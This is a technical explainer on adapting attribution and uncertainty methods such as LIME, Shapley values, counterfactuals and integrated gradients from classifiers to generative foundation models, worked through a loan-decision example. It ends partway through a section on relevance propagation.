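# Explaining foundation models and measuring their uncertainty with methods made for classifiers

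## What the classifier methods assume and what a foundation model changes

Researchers in explainable AI try to establish why a model gave a particular output, and those in uncertainty quantification try to establish how far a person should trust it. Both groups designed most of their standard methods for conventional classifiers, which are trained for one task and score each label in a short, fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam".

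Organizations now use foundation models for many of the tasks they once gave to classifiers. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The most familiar are large language models, which generate text. A language model can do a classifier's job, often with no special training, but most of what the older methods assume about a classifier is false of a language model, or true only after much extra work.

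### One loan application, two models

Suppose a lender receives a loan application. Its conventional classifier takes in 12 numbers, such as income, loan amount, debt relative to income and length of credit history, and returns "decline, 0.83". The lender sends the same application, written out as text, to a language model. The model returns a paragraph that recommends declining, mentions high debts and a short employment record, and adds that a smaller loan might be acceptable.

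Neither output shows why the model gave it or how reliable it is. Pratama and Tseng (2026) point out in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* that a declined loan applicant in most jurisdictions has a right to be told why, and that the supervisor wants to know whether the stated reason is the one that produced the decision. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act provides for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously harms someone. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) cite this article as a motive for their work in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*.

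In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison on about 396,000 real loans, each with 12 numeric and 9 categorical fields. They trained a classifier built from decision trees on 80% of the records. They gave three language models the same fields as lines of text and asked for a probability of repayment and a brief explanation. The classifier ranked a repaid loan above a defaulted one 73% of the time, while the language models did so 61% to 67% of the time. The language models were small ones from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence about current models, but the set-up is exactly the same as the lender's.

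### How each model arrives at its output

The classifier's 0.83 comes out of a function called the softmax. The model first computes a raw score for each label, z₁ for "decline" and z₂ for "approve", and the softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(decline) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

Raw scores of 1.59 and 0 give a probability of 0.83, but the share of decisions with that probability that are correct may not be 83%. Calibration is how closely the two match.

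A language model uses the same function on a far longer list. Its list is a vocabulary of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. In the notation of *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026), the model is a function from any sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next one. Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until a designated stop token turns up. This is autoregressive generation. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

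p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This product is the probability of the exact wording, but the lender wanted to know about the decision, so the product is not the counterpart of the classifier's 0.83. If each of 100 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the paragraph would have a probability of about one in 38,000. The same paragraph with one synonym swapped would have its own tiny probability.

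The software usually picks the next token by sampling, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is: the raw scores are divided by it before the softmax. If two candidate tokens have the earlier scores of 1.59 and 0, the likelier one has probability 0.83 at temperature 1, 0.96 at temperature 0.5, and 0.69 at temperature 2. Near temperature zero, the likelier token is picked almost every time, so researchers who wanted repeatable output used to turn the temperature down. Some providers no longer allow that. According to *Claude Fable 5*, AWS's documentation for a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, the temperature must be 1.0 or unset. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did not allow a temperature setting either.

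Two stages of training shape a foundation model's probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The probabilities are then estimates of how text continues. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions by showing it examples of good replies and using reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more probable. After this stage, the probabilities also reflect which replies earned high ratings, so a confident "decline" is not guaranteed to be well founded.

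### What the user can see

The lender owns its classifier and can inspect all of it. How much of the language model the lender can inspect depends on the provider, and there are roughly three levels of access. A user who has the weights can compute anything from them, including gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input or weight changed slightly. At the second level, the user sees only the reply and the probabilities of its tokens, and perhaps those of a few likely alternatives. At the third, the user sees only the text of the reply.

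The middle level, access to token probabilities, is shrinking. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tabulates what the main closed models return. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 give probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step. GPT-5 gives none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give at most five, and only in some configurations. Google's Gemini supplied probabilities at version 2.5 Pro and stopped at 3.0 Pro. Anthropic's Claude models never supplied them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and found that 164 of the 710 model endpoints that responded (23%) returned probabilities.

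*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed interfaces report probabilities for the tokens the model generated but will not score text that the user supplies. If the model wrote a refusal, the lender cannot use such an interface to find out how probable a given letter of approval would have been.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of the field, treat the two as separate things to evaluate, and the loan case shows why. High debts and a short employment record are the reasons a loan officer would expect, so the explanation looks plausible, but nothing in the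 paragraph shows that they influenced the decision.

Pratama and Tseng calculated how much each field had raised or lowered a classifier's estimate of default risk, then gave the top four factors to a small language model and had it write two or three sentences for the reader. In one case they audited, the model wrote that three of the four factors raised the risk when, according to the calculation, they lowered it. One case with a small model doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does show that fluent prose can contradict the figures it is supposed to report.

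In a 2021 Stanford report, written when GPT-3 was the leading example, Bommasani and colleagues divided the problem of explaining a foundation model into what it can do, why it gives a particular output, and how it works inside. Even the first part was hard, since nobody had a list of the tasks GPT-3 could perform. They also doubted that an explanation of one output would apply to others. A foundation model might use the same mechanisms across tasks, or it might in effect be many models, with the parts that do arithmetic largely separate from the parts that translate French. In the second case, every task would need its own explanation.

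The same report warned that explanation methods could be unfaithful to the model and lead people to trust unsound models, and that they often required full access to the model. It also cast doubt on training models to explain themselves, because language models are good at producing plausible text with no grounding in truth. Five years later, anyone can get a self-explanation by asking a model for one, and very few people outside the companies have full access to the leading closed models.

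### What the older methods take for granted

Most of the other assumptions depend on there being a fixed list of labels. The lender's classifier can decline or approve, so one can compare the two scores or count how often "decline" was right. The language model might decline, approve a smaller sum or ask for two more payslips, and it could word each reply in thousands of ways. Goethals and colleagues list four obstacles to applying one family of classifier explanations to generative systems, and the first is that the output is neither discrete nor one-dimensional. Somebody has to decide which replies give the same answer before counting anything.

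A classifier also gives one number to explain, the 0.83, whereas a reply has a probability at every token. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows why it matters which probability one chooses to explain. Each generated token is an output when it appears and an input from then on. Suppose the model has already written "the applicant's debts are high relative to income, so the recommendation is to". Those words strongly predict "decline". One can legitimately ask how the application led to "decline" or how the model's own half-finished sentence did, and the answers differ. Nguyen tested this on 120 general-knowledge questions with an attribution method, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. When every token in the model's input could receive credit, the model's own earlier tokens took 29% and the user's question 25%. Nguyen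 calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude from such figures that the question did not matter much. The scores explain one next token given all the text before it, and the earlier generated tokens themselves depend on the question.

Explanation methods made for classifiers also assume that the same input always produces the same output. The classifier returns 0.83 every time it is given the same 12 numbers. This allows simple explanations, such as one that Goethals and colleagues quote from the credit literature, that the applicant would have received the loan had it been $16,000 smaller. When a foundation model's reply is sampled, running the unchanged application again might also produce an approval, so a single approval after the loan is reduced doesn't show that the reduction caused it. The explanation has to describe how the change shifts the probability of approval, and estimating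 that takes many runs. Even when runs agree on the answer, they can reach it by different lines of reasoning, as Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. The lender could get two refusals with different sets of reasons but can send the applicant only one letter.

Many explanation methods, including LIME and those based on Shapley values, change or remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. They work best when the input has only a few features and each can sensibly be removed. Twelve fields have 4,096 possible subsets, whereas the words in a 300-word application have about 10⁹⁰. Approximations avoid testing every subset, but even with an efficient one, AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 model calls to explain a single loan with 21 fields. By their formula, treating 1,000 words one at a time would take some 20,000 calls, and inputs can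 be much longer, since AWS lists an input limit of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5. Removing words also causes a problem that tables of numbers don't have. A missing income can be replaced with an average, but removing words damages grammar and word order. One can delete a phrase, mask it or replace it with a synonym, and each choice may give a different explanation.

Some methods trace a prediction to the training data, which requires access to the data and enough compute to retrain the model. Pratama and Tseng trained their credit model on 26,064 records, so retraining it without one of them is a modest job. The small language models in the experiment by AlMarri and colleagues processed between 8 and 18 trillion tokens in pretraining alone. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their training data, and repeating a pretraining run to see what one document contributed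 is impractical. Estimating uncertainty is difficult for similar reasons. An established approach, called an ensemble, compares several versions of a model to see where they disagree. Of the 11 ensemble methods in the survey by Ou and colleagues, seven require full training and all require the weights.

Access to the internals is therefore also an assumption, and a lender that rents its language model lacks that access. Having the weights is not always enough. Writing about medical imaging in *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) argue that these models may be too unwieldy for traditional post-hoc explanation methods, which are applied after the fact without changing the model. They add that foundation models come without information about the uncertainty in their weights, which some principled methods need.

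To check a classifier's confidence, the lender can set aside past applications whose outcomes it knows and see how often the classifier was right when its score was 0.83. Conformal prediction, which builds sets of labels that contain the correct one at a chosen rate, also relies on such held-back cases. Both methods assume that new applications resemble the old ones. A recession can break this assumption for a classifier, but there are many more ways to break it for a language model. People can prompt the same model on any subject, and small changes in wording can affect its accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues cite work in which GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews depended on whether the unfinished sentence after the review introduced the verdict in the third person ("her sentiment") or the first ("my overall feeling"). Providers also replace their models, and a check carried out on last year's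 model may not hold for its successor. Hsiao had models judge the accuracy of texts after a warning about overconfidence, then added an instruction to argue both sides first. The added instruction significantly lowered the accuracy of three of the five older models and none of the five newer ones.

Finally, the classifier methods deal with one prediction at a time. AWS describes Claude Fable 5 as able to work on its own on tasks lasting several days and to delegate parts of them to other agents. A lender might have such a system fetch the credit report, convert a foreign salary, compare the result with the lending policy and then write its paragraph. If it converted the salary incorrectly, even an entirely faithful explanation of the last step could miss the error, and a high confidence in the refusal would be based on the wrong income.

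## Explaining generated text by changing parts of the prompt

One can test whether a sentence in a loan application mattered by deleting it, running the model again and checking whether the output changes. Methods that do this systematically are a form of input attribution. They suit a lender that rents its model, because they need only prompts and outputs. The three best-known versions are leave-one-out, LIME and the Shapley value. All three explain a single, repeatable number, so they must be adapted before they can explain a language model's text.

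### Three ways of scoring the parts of an input

Let v(S) be the score a classifier gives to "decline" when the application contains only the parts in the set S. N is the set of all parts, and ∅ is the set with no parts.

Leave-one-out removes one part at a time. The score of part i is the drop that its removal causes:

score(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, removes random groups of parts and fits a simple formula to the results. It describes each altered input by a list z, with a 1 for every part it keeps and a 0 for every part it removes. It then finds the weights w that minimize

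Σ π(z) · (v(z) − w·z)²

usually with a penalty for complicated formulas. The factor π(z) is larger for altered inputs that resemble the original, so the formula fits best near the case in question. The weight wᵢ is the score of part i.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the parts to an empty application one by one, and noting how much v rises when part i arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

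φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, n is the number of parts, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

People like Shapley values because they obey certain rules, or axioms. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, work with three of them:

- **Efficiency:** the scores of all parts add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole effect of the input.
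- **Symmetry:** two parts that make the same difference to every set receive the same score.
- **Null player:** a part that never makes any difference receives zero.

A small example shows why efficiency is useful. Suppose an application contains two damaging sentences, one about a bankruptcy and one about six missed payments, and either is enough for the classifier to decline. The value v is 1 if at least one sentence is present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives both sentences 0, because removing either one doesn't change the decision. These scores imply that the two sentences had no effect, even though they determined the decision. With Shapley values, whichever sentence comes first raises v from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

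Now suppose the sentences report a low income and a large debt, and the classifier declines only if both are present. Removing either one reverses the decision, so leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 1. The scores sum to 2, but removing both sentences changes the output by only 1. Naudot and colleagues use this game to prove that leave-one-out violates efficiency. Each sentence's Shapley value is again 1/2, because adding a sentence changes the decision only when the other is already present, which is the case in half of the orderings.

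LIME's result depends on π. If all four versions of the application count equally, and the formula may include a constant, LIME gives each sentence a weight of 1/2 in both examples. If nearly all the weight goes to versions with at most one sentence missing, LIME reproduces the leave-one-out scores.

### Turning a reply into a number

A language model returns a letter to the applicant rather than a number, so someone has to define v. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns generated text into a number. Their framework, MExGen, can use several different scalarizers.

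One of them requires token probabilities. It holds the model's original reply fixed and computes how likely the model would have been to write that same reply to an altered prompt:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the altered prompt and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original reply. Dividing the sum over these tokens by ℓ gives an average per token. If the reply is a single token, the formula reduces to the log probability that people already use to explain text classifiers.

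When the user can see only the text of the reply, Monteiro Paes and colleagues run the model on the altered prompt and measure how close the new reply is to the old one. They tried five measures. The simplest converts both replies into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and takes the cosine of the angle between them. BERTScore, a related measure, compares the replies using a small language model. Two others use a helper model to compute how probable the original reply would be as a rewriting or summary of the new one. The last uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows logically from another.

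The choice of scalarizer substantially affects the explanation. When they explained the same news summaries with each scalarizer, the rankings from the five text-only scalarizers correlated with one another at 0.68 to 0.95, but with the ranking from log probabilities at only 0.43 to 0.58. They recommend log probabilities where available, because that ranking also did well when they judged it by the other scalarizers. Among the text-only scalarizers, BERTScore gave the ranking closest to the one from log probabilities.

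Similarity to the original reply is also a poor measure of what the lender cares about. Letters approving and declining a loan can share most of their wording, so a similarity score could be high even when the decision is reversed. If only the decision matters, it is safer to have a second program extract it from each letter and to use that as v.

### Keeping the number of model calls down

Exact Shapley values require computing v for every subset of the parts. The classifier's 12 fields have 4,096 subsets, while 30 sentences have about a billion. A program that follows the formula literally makes even more calls, because it recomputes v(S) each time the subset S appears. Naudot and colleagues put the total at n · 2ⁿ calls for n parts, which is 49,152 for 12 fields.

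MExGen makes fewer calls partly by starting with large units. It scores whole sentences first, then splits a sentence into phrases or words only if its score passes a threshold and is among the highest few. It then scores the resulting mix of units. Suppose the 30 sentences contain 150 phrases and the method uses ten calls per unit. Scoring the sentences takes 300 calls. Splitting the top three into five phrases each leaves 42 units, which take another 420 calls. The total is 720 calls, compared with 1,500 for scoring every phrase from the start.

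Ten calls per unit is enough only because Monteiro Paes and colleagues also changed the algorithms. Standard LIME draws thousands of altered inputs, even for a short text. Their variant, C-LIME, draws five or ten per unit and removes only a few units at a time, which keeps the altered prompts close to the original. L-SHAP, a variant of the Shapley value, considers only subsets of a unit's neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, there are four subsets. Each subset needs one call with the unit and one without, so 30 sentences take at most 240 calls.

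These savings mean that both methods can miss the effect of removing two sentences together, as in the bankruptcy example. If the bankruptcy is in sentence 3 and the missed payments are in sentence 28, L-SHAP with a small neighbourhood never removes both at once, so both score 0, as with leave-one-out. C-LIME could remove both, but 30 sentences form 435 pairs. Even if all 300 altered prompts removed two sentences at random, this pair would come up less than once on average.

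Larger units are also easier to read. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, compute Shapley values for whole requirements in a programming request, such as a rule about upper and lower case, because developers don't reason one token at a time. They tested the method by adding irrelevant material to prompts and confirming that the model's output stayed the same. The additions scored close to zero, as expected. But an unchanged output doesn't always justify a score of zero. Adding the missed payments to an application that already mentions the bankruptcy also leaves the output unchanged, yet the missed payments have a Shapley value of 1/2.

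### How well MExGen works

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summaries of news articles from the XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail collections, and on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They removed the highest-ranked parts of each text first and measured how fast the score of the original reply fell. The table gives the area under that curve for the top 20% of tokens. Higher numbers are better, but they can only be compared within a row. The researchers compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a method from a software library for Shapley values, and allowed PartitionSHAP at least as many model calls.

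| Task and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
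| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 |

MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight cases. More surprisingly, leave-one-out was never more than 2.5 points behind the best MExGen variant, although it makes only one call per unit and fails badly on the two-sentence examples. Fully redundant passages may have been rare in these texts, or C-LIME and L-SHAP, which remove only a few units at a time, may have missed them too.

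The same researchers compared MExGen with self-explanation. They numbered the parts of each article and had the model rank them by importance to the summary it had written. With Granite-3.3-8B, a small model from IBM, the self-rankings scored 9.5 on XSUM and 7.1 on CNN/Daily Mail, while C-LIME with log probabilities scored 18.9 and 17.3. The gap was smaller with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, whose self-rankings scored 10.5 against 12.7 on XSUM and 13.5 against 14.1 on CNN/Daily Mail, where they tied with leave-one-out. The comparison somewhat favours MExGen, because the test measured changes in the same number that MExGen had used to produce its rankings. DeepSeek-V3 is also an old model, and the stronger of the two models did better, so the gap may not persist today.

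Finally, they showed explanations of ten summaries to 88 people at a large technology company who work with language models. When asked which explained the summary better, 57% chose the version based on BERTScore and 35% chose the version based on log probabilities. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, though the two had performed almost identically in the automated tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss, which seems too generous. The participants could not see what had caused the summaries, so their votes are evidence of how plausible the explanations were, and the researchers note that the study measured perceptions.

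### Letting a smaller model stand in

Even a few hundred calls per explanation add up if the lender handles thousands of applications. Two methods from 2026 replace most of the calls to the closed model with calls to a small model that the user controls.

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model once to get its reply. A small open model then computes how probable that reply is under many altered versions of the prompt, and a LIME-style formula turns the results into scores. The method judges how far each altered prompt is from the original using rotary positional embeddings (RoPE), which represent word order inside a model. On 50 general-knowledge questions with five hand-labelled influential words each, RoPE-LIME reached an F1 score of 0.51, where F1 measures overlap with the labels and 1 is a perfect match. gSMILE, an earlier method that sends every altered prompt to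 the closed model, reached 0.37. On HotpotQA, where the task was to find the sentences that support an answer, RoPE-LIME scored 0.93 against 0.85 for leave-one-out on texts of two or three sentences, and 0.46 against 0.27 on texts of nine to eleven. RoPE-LIME's HotpotQA figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of several settings for each text length, chosen on the same examples.

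A deeper problem is that these scores show which words make the reply more likely under an 8-billion-parameter open model, and the closed model may have relied on other words. The test could not reveal such a discrepancy because it compared the scores with people's judgments of which words were influential, and those judgments can also be wrong about the closed model.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, fit their stand-in to the model they want to explain. They collect the model's replies to many prompts and train a network to assign low "energy" to prompts and replies that belong together and high energy to mismatched ones. They then use this network to train a second one, which takes a prompt and one sentence of the reply and marks the prompt sentences that influenced it. Collecting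 the data takes 20,000 calls to the closed model, and explanations after that take none. Their version of LIME used 1,000 calls per prompt, so they calculate that it would reach the same total after 20 prompts. C-LIME, at ten calls per sentence and with the 15 sentences of a typical prompt in their tests, would reach it after about 133.

Rezaee and colleagues tested the method on models that wrote short biographies from lists of facts. They compared how well a reply sentence survived when the model received only the marked prompt sentences with how well it survived when those were removed. A bigger gap is better. When another model judged survival by whether the sentence still followed from the new text, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.108, against 0.131 for LIME and 0.066 for the model's own account of what had influenced it. For Gemma-2-9B it was 0.228, against 0.250 for LIME and 0.289 for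 the model's own account. By this measure, the method comes close to LIME but beats self-explanation for only one of the two models. When survival was measured by cosine similarity instead, the method fell far behind LIME, with 0.023 against 0.301 for Llama. A network that learns which sentences tend to go together can identify likely sources, but its training includes the effect of removing a sentence only in an optional extra stage.

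### When the reply is sampled

So far v(S) has been a fixed number. If the model samples its replies, v(S) may be 0.6 on one run and 0.4 on the next. Naudot and colleagues prove that this breaks the efficiency axiom, and two sentences a and b are enough to see how. Their Shapley values are

φ(a) = ½ [v(a) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(ab) − v(b)]

φ(b) = ½ [v(b) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(ab) − v(a)]

In the sum of the two scores, v(a) and v(b) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave v(ab) − v(∅), as efficiency requires. But if the program calls the model again each time it needs a value, v(a) could be 0.6 in the first line and 0.4 in the second. Then 0.1 is left over, and the scores no longer add up to the effect they are supposed to divide.

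*llmSHAP* addresses this by running the model once for each subset, caching the result and reusing it wherever the subset comes up. The terms cancel again, and the number of calls falls from n · 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ. However, Naudot and colleagues point out that the explanation then makes the model look less random than it is. The scores add up exactly, but they describe one set of random draws, and clearing the cache and starting again would give different scores. Averaging several replies per subset reduces the noise, though the scores still won't add up exactly if the program draws new replies each time. The program can also cache the averages.

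The other axioms guarantee less than they seem to. The paper counts symmetry and the null-player rule as satisfied even with fresh draws, because a part that is never observed to change v does score zero. But with sampled replies, even an irrelevant sentence will almost always appear to change v a little, so the null-player rule rarely applies.

*llmSHAP* also includes a method that needs fewer model calls. It moves a window along the prompt, computes Shapley values among the parts inside it and averages the results for each part. With a window of three sentences, a 30-sentence prompt needs 28 × 8 = 224 calls. This method violates efficiency even without any randomness. Consider four parts, a, b, c and d, and a window of two. The value is 1 for {a, b}, 1 for {b, c}, 2 for all four together and 0 for every other set. If the parts outside the window are left out, a and b get 1/2 each in the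 first window, b and c get 1/2 each in the second, and c and d get nothing in the third. The averages are 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, which sum to 5/4 instead of 2. Symmetry also fails, because a and c are interchangeable but receive 1/2 and 1/4. The algorithm that Naudot and colleagues specify keeps the parts outside the window in. The scores then sum to 13/4, so efficiency still fails.

Another way to handle randomness is to compare distributions of replies rather than single values. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace a word with a close neighbour and collect many replies to each version of the prompt. They measure how much the replies to the original prompt differ from one another, and count the word as important only if the replies to the altered prompt differ from the original ones by more than that. A statistical test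 gives the probability that chance would produce such a difference. In one illustration, a model giving legal advice was sensitive to a person's name, which should have been irrelevant. Their evidence is mainly illustrations like this one, so it is hard to say how the method compares with the others.

### Filling the gaps that deletion leaves

Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves readable text, but deleting individual words often doesn't. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, give the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad". A model trained on ordinary prose may react to the broken grammar as well as to the missing words, and LIME can't separate the two effects.

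LIME-LLM uses a language model to fill the gaps. For each altered input, it chooses which words to keep verbatim and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 replace the rest with fluent text. Claude is instructed to preserve the classifier's label in half of the 20 versions and to push the text towards a different label in the other half. Keeping the chosen words unchanged matters because a free paraphrase changes vocabulary, tone and syntax at once, so nobody can tell which change had the effect.

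Mihaila and colleagues compared the resulting scores with the words that human annotators had marked as important in 150 short texts. They measured the chance that a marked word outranks an unmarked one, which would be 0.5 for random scores. LIME-LLM got 0.68 on film reviews, 0.63 on hateful posts and 0.60 on ungrammatical sentences. Standard LIME got 0.51, 0.34 and 0.26, so it did worse than random on the last two tasks.

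Some of the agreement with human annotators may reflect which words Claude, the replacement model, treats as important in a review, rather than which words the classifier relies on. To push a film review towards "positive", Claude has to choose words that would make it positive, and the method masks words that look important in advance, such as strongly emotional ones. With GPT-4.1 in place of Claude, the score on film reviews fell from 0.68 to 0.58, so the results do depend on the model that fills the gaps. All of the tests were on small classifiers, so they don't show whether the method helps with generated text.

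Replacing a phrase also measures something different from deleting it. Deleting "the applicant went bankrupt in March" shows what the model would have written without that information. Replacing it with "the applicant changed jobs in March" adds a fact that was never in the application, so the score measures the effect of the bankruptcy relative to that of the job change.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

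The Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 in both of the two-sentence examples, but the applicant with a low income and a large debt could get the loan by fixing either problem, while the one with a bankruptcy and missed payments would have to fix both. Counterfactual explanations show this difference. For a classifier that maps an input x to an output y, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) defines a counterfactual explanation as a different input x′ that leads to a specific different output y′. Researchers generally look for the smallest such change, as in the example of the loan that would have been approved if it had been $16,000 smaller.

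With two labels, it is obvious whether the output has changed. With generated text, nearly every edit to the prompt changes the reply somehow, so the user has to specify what kind of change counts. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, write the problem as

minimize f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, y₀, y) ≥ δ

where x₀ and y₀ are the original prompt and reply, x is an edited prompt and y is the reply to it. The function f counts the edits, and g is a score of the user's choosing that has to reach the threshold δ. Their algorithm, CELL, masks pieces of the prompt, fills them with new words, sends the edited prompts to the model and continues from the most promising ones until it passes the threshold or runs out of calls. In one example, a model gave an informative answer about its job only when "worst part" became "most important part".

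The choice of g largely determines whether an explanation exists. With Llama-3.1-8B and prompts on moral questions, CELL found an edit that led to a less helpful reply for 89% to 95% of the prompts, depending on the size of the pieces. It found an edit that led to a contradictory reply for only 58% to 71%.

CELL compares one reply to the original prompt with one reply to the edited prompt, so some of its successes may be due to chance. In a separate test, the share of edited prompts whose replies contradicted the original reply rose from 75% at temperature 0.25 to 84% at temperature 1.75. We would expect such a rise if random variation caused some of the contradictions.

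Goethals and colleagues deal with randomness by running each prompt many times. A separate classifier scores every reply for some property, such as negative sentiment, and the user picks a summary of the scores and a threshold. An explanation is a minimal set of words or sentences whose removal moves the summary across the threshold, meaning that removing only part of the set would not. The applicant with the bankruptcy would therefore get one explanation containing both sentences, and the applicant with the low income would get two explanations of one sentence each.

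In one example, GPT-2 received the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories were negative, but some were positive. Removing "horrible" raised the average sentiment above zero, so by that criterion the word is the explanation. Many stories were still negative, so a user who wanted very negative stories to be rare would have got a different explanation, or none. For toxic language, the average is irrelevant. If 3% of replies are toxic, the explanation should identify which words to remove so that practically none are.

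The number of runs matters as much as the threshold. Goethals and colleagues looked for words in news headlines that led a model to write right-leaning articles. They ran each version of a headline ten times and counted a word as an explanation if fewer than five of the ten articles leaned right when it was masked. Their published example produced right-leaning text 80% of the time. At that rate, an irrelevant word would pass by chance less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were 60%, an irrelevant word would pass 17% of the time, and a headline of 12 irrelevant words would yield at least one false explanation nearly nine times in ten. At the same 60% rate, using 100 runs per version would reduce the risk for each word to below 2%, but would take ten times as much computation.

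## Explaining generated text with gradients and attention

Someone who has a model's weights can explain an output without altering the prompt hundreds of times. Gradient methods use calculus to estimate how the model's score would respond to a small change in each input. Relevance propagation traces the score back through the model's arithmetic, and attention methods use the attention weights that the model computes as it processes the text.

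### Gradients and integrated gradients

Let F(x) be a classifier's score for "decline", where x₁, …, xₙ are the input numbers. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes as xᵢ rises slightly with the other inputs fixed. If the gradient for debt is 0.02 per $1,000, another $1,000 of debt would raise the score by about 0.02. Multiplying each gradient by its input's value gives a quick attribution score called gradient × input.

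Gradients fail where the score has levelled off. Suppose F(x) = min(x, 1), so that the score rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason the score isn't 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this case to motivate integrated gradients. Their method starts from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the gradient along the way:

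IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct score of 1.

Integrated gradients scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property, called completeness, corresponds to the efficiency axiom for Shapley values, but the two methods can divide the total differently. Suppose a lender rates income and credit history, and the approval score is the lower of the two ratings, F = min(x₁, x₂). The baseline is (0, 0), and the applicant has 1 for income and 3 for history. Along the path from the baseline to the applicant, the ratings are α and 3α, so income is always the lower one. The gradient is 1 for income and 0 for history throughout, so income gets a score of 1 and history gets 0. Shapley values give each 1/2. Sundararajan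 and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also argued that certain axioms single out their method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples, and they supply sets of axioms that do single it out.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) began as a way to score the pixels behind an image classifier's prediction. It starts with the output score, calls it relevance, and hands it back one layer at a time. For a layer that multiplies its inputs zᵢ by fixed weights wᵢⱼ and adds the results, the basic rule is

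Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖwₖⱼ ] · Rⱼ

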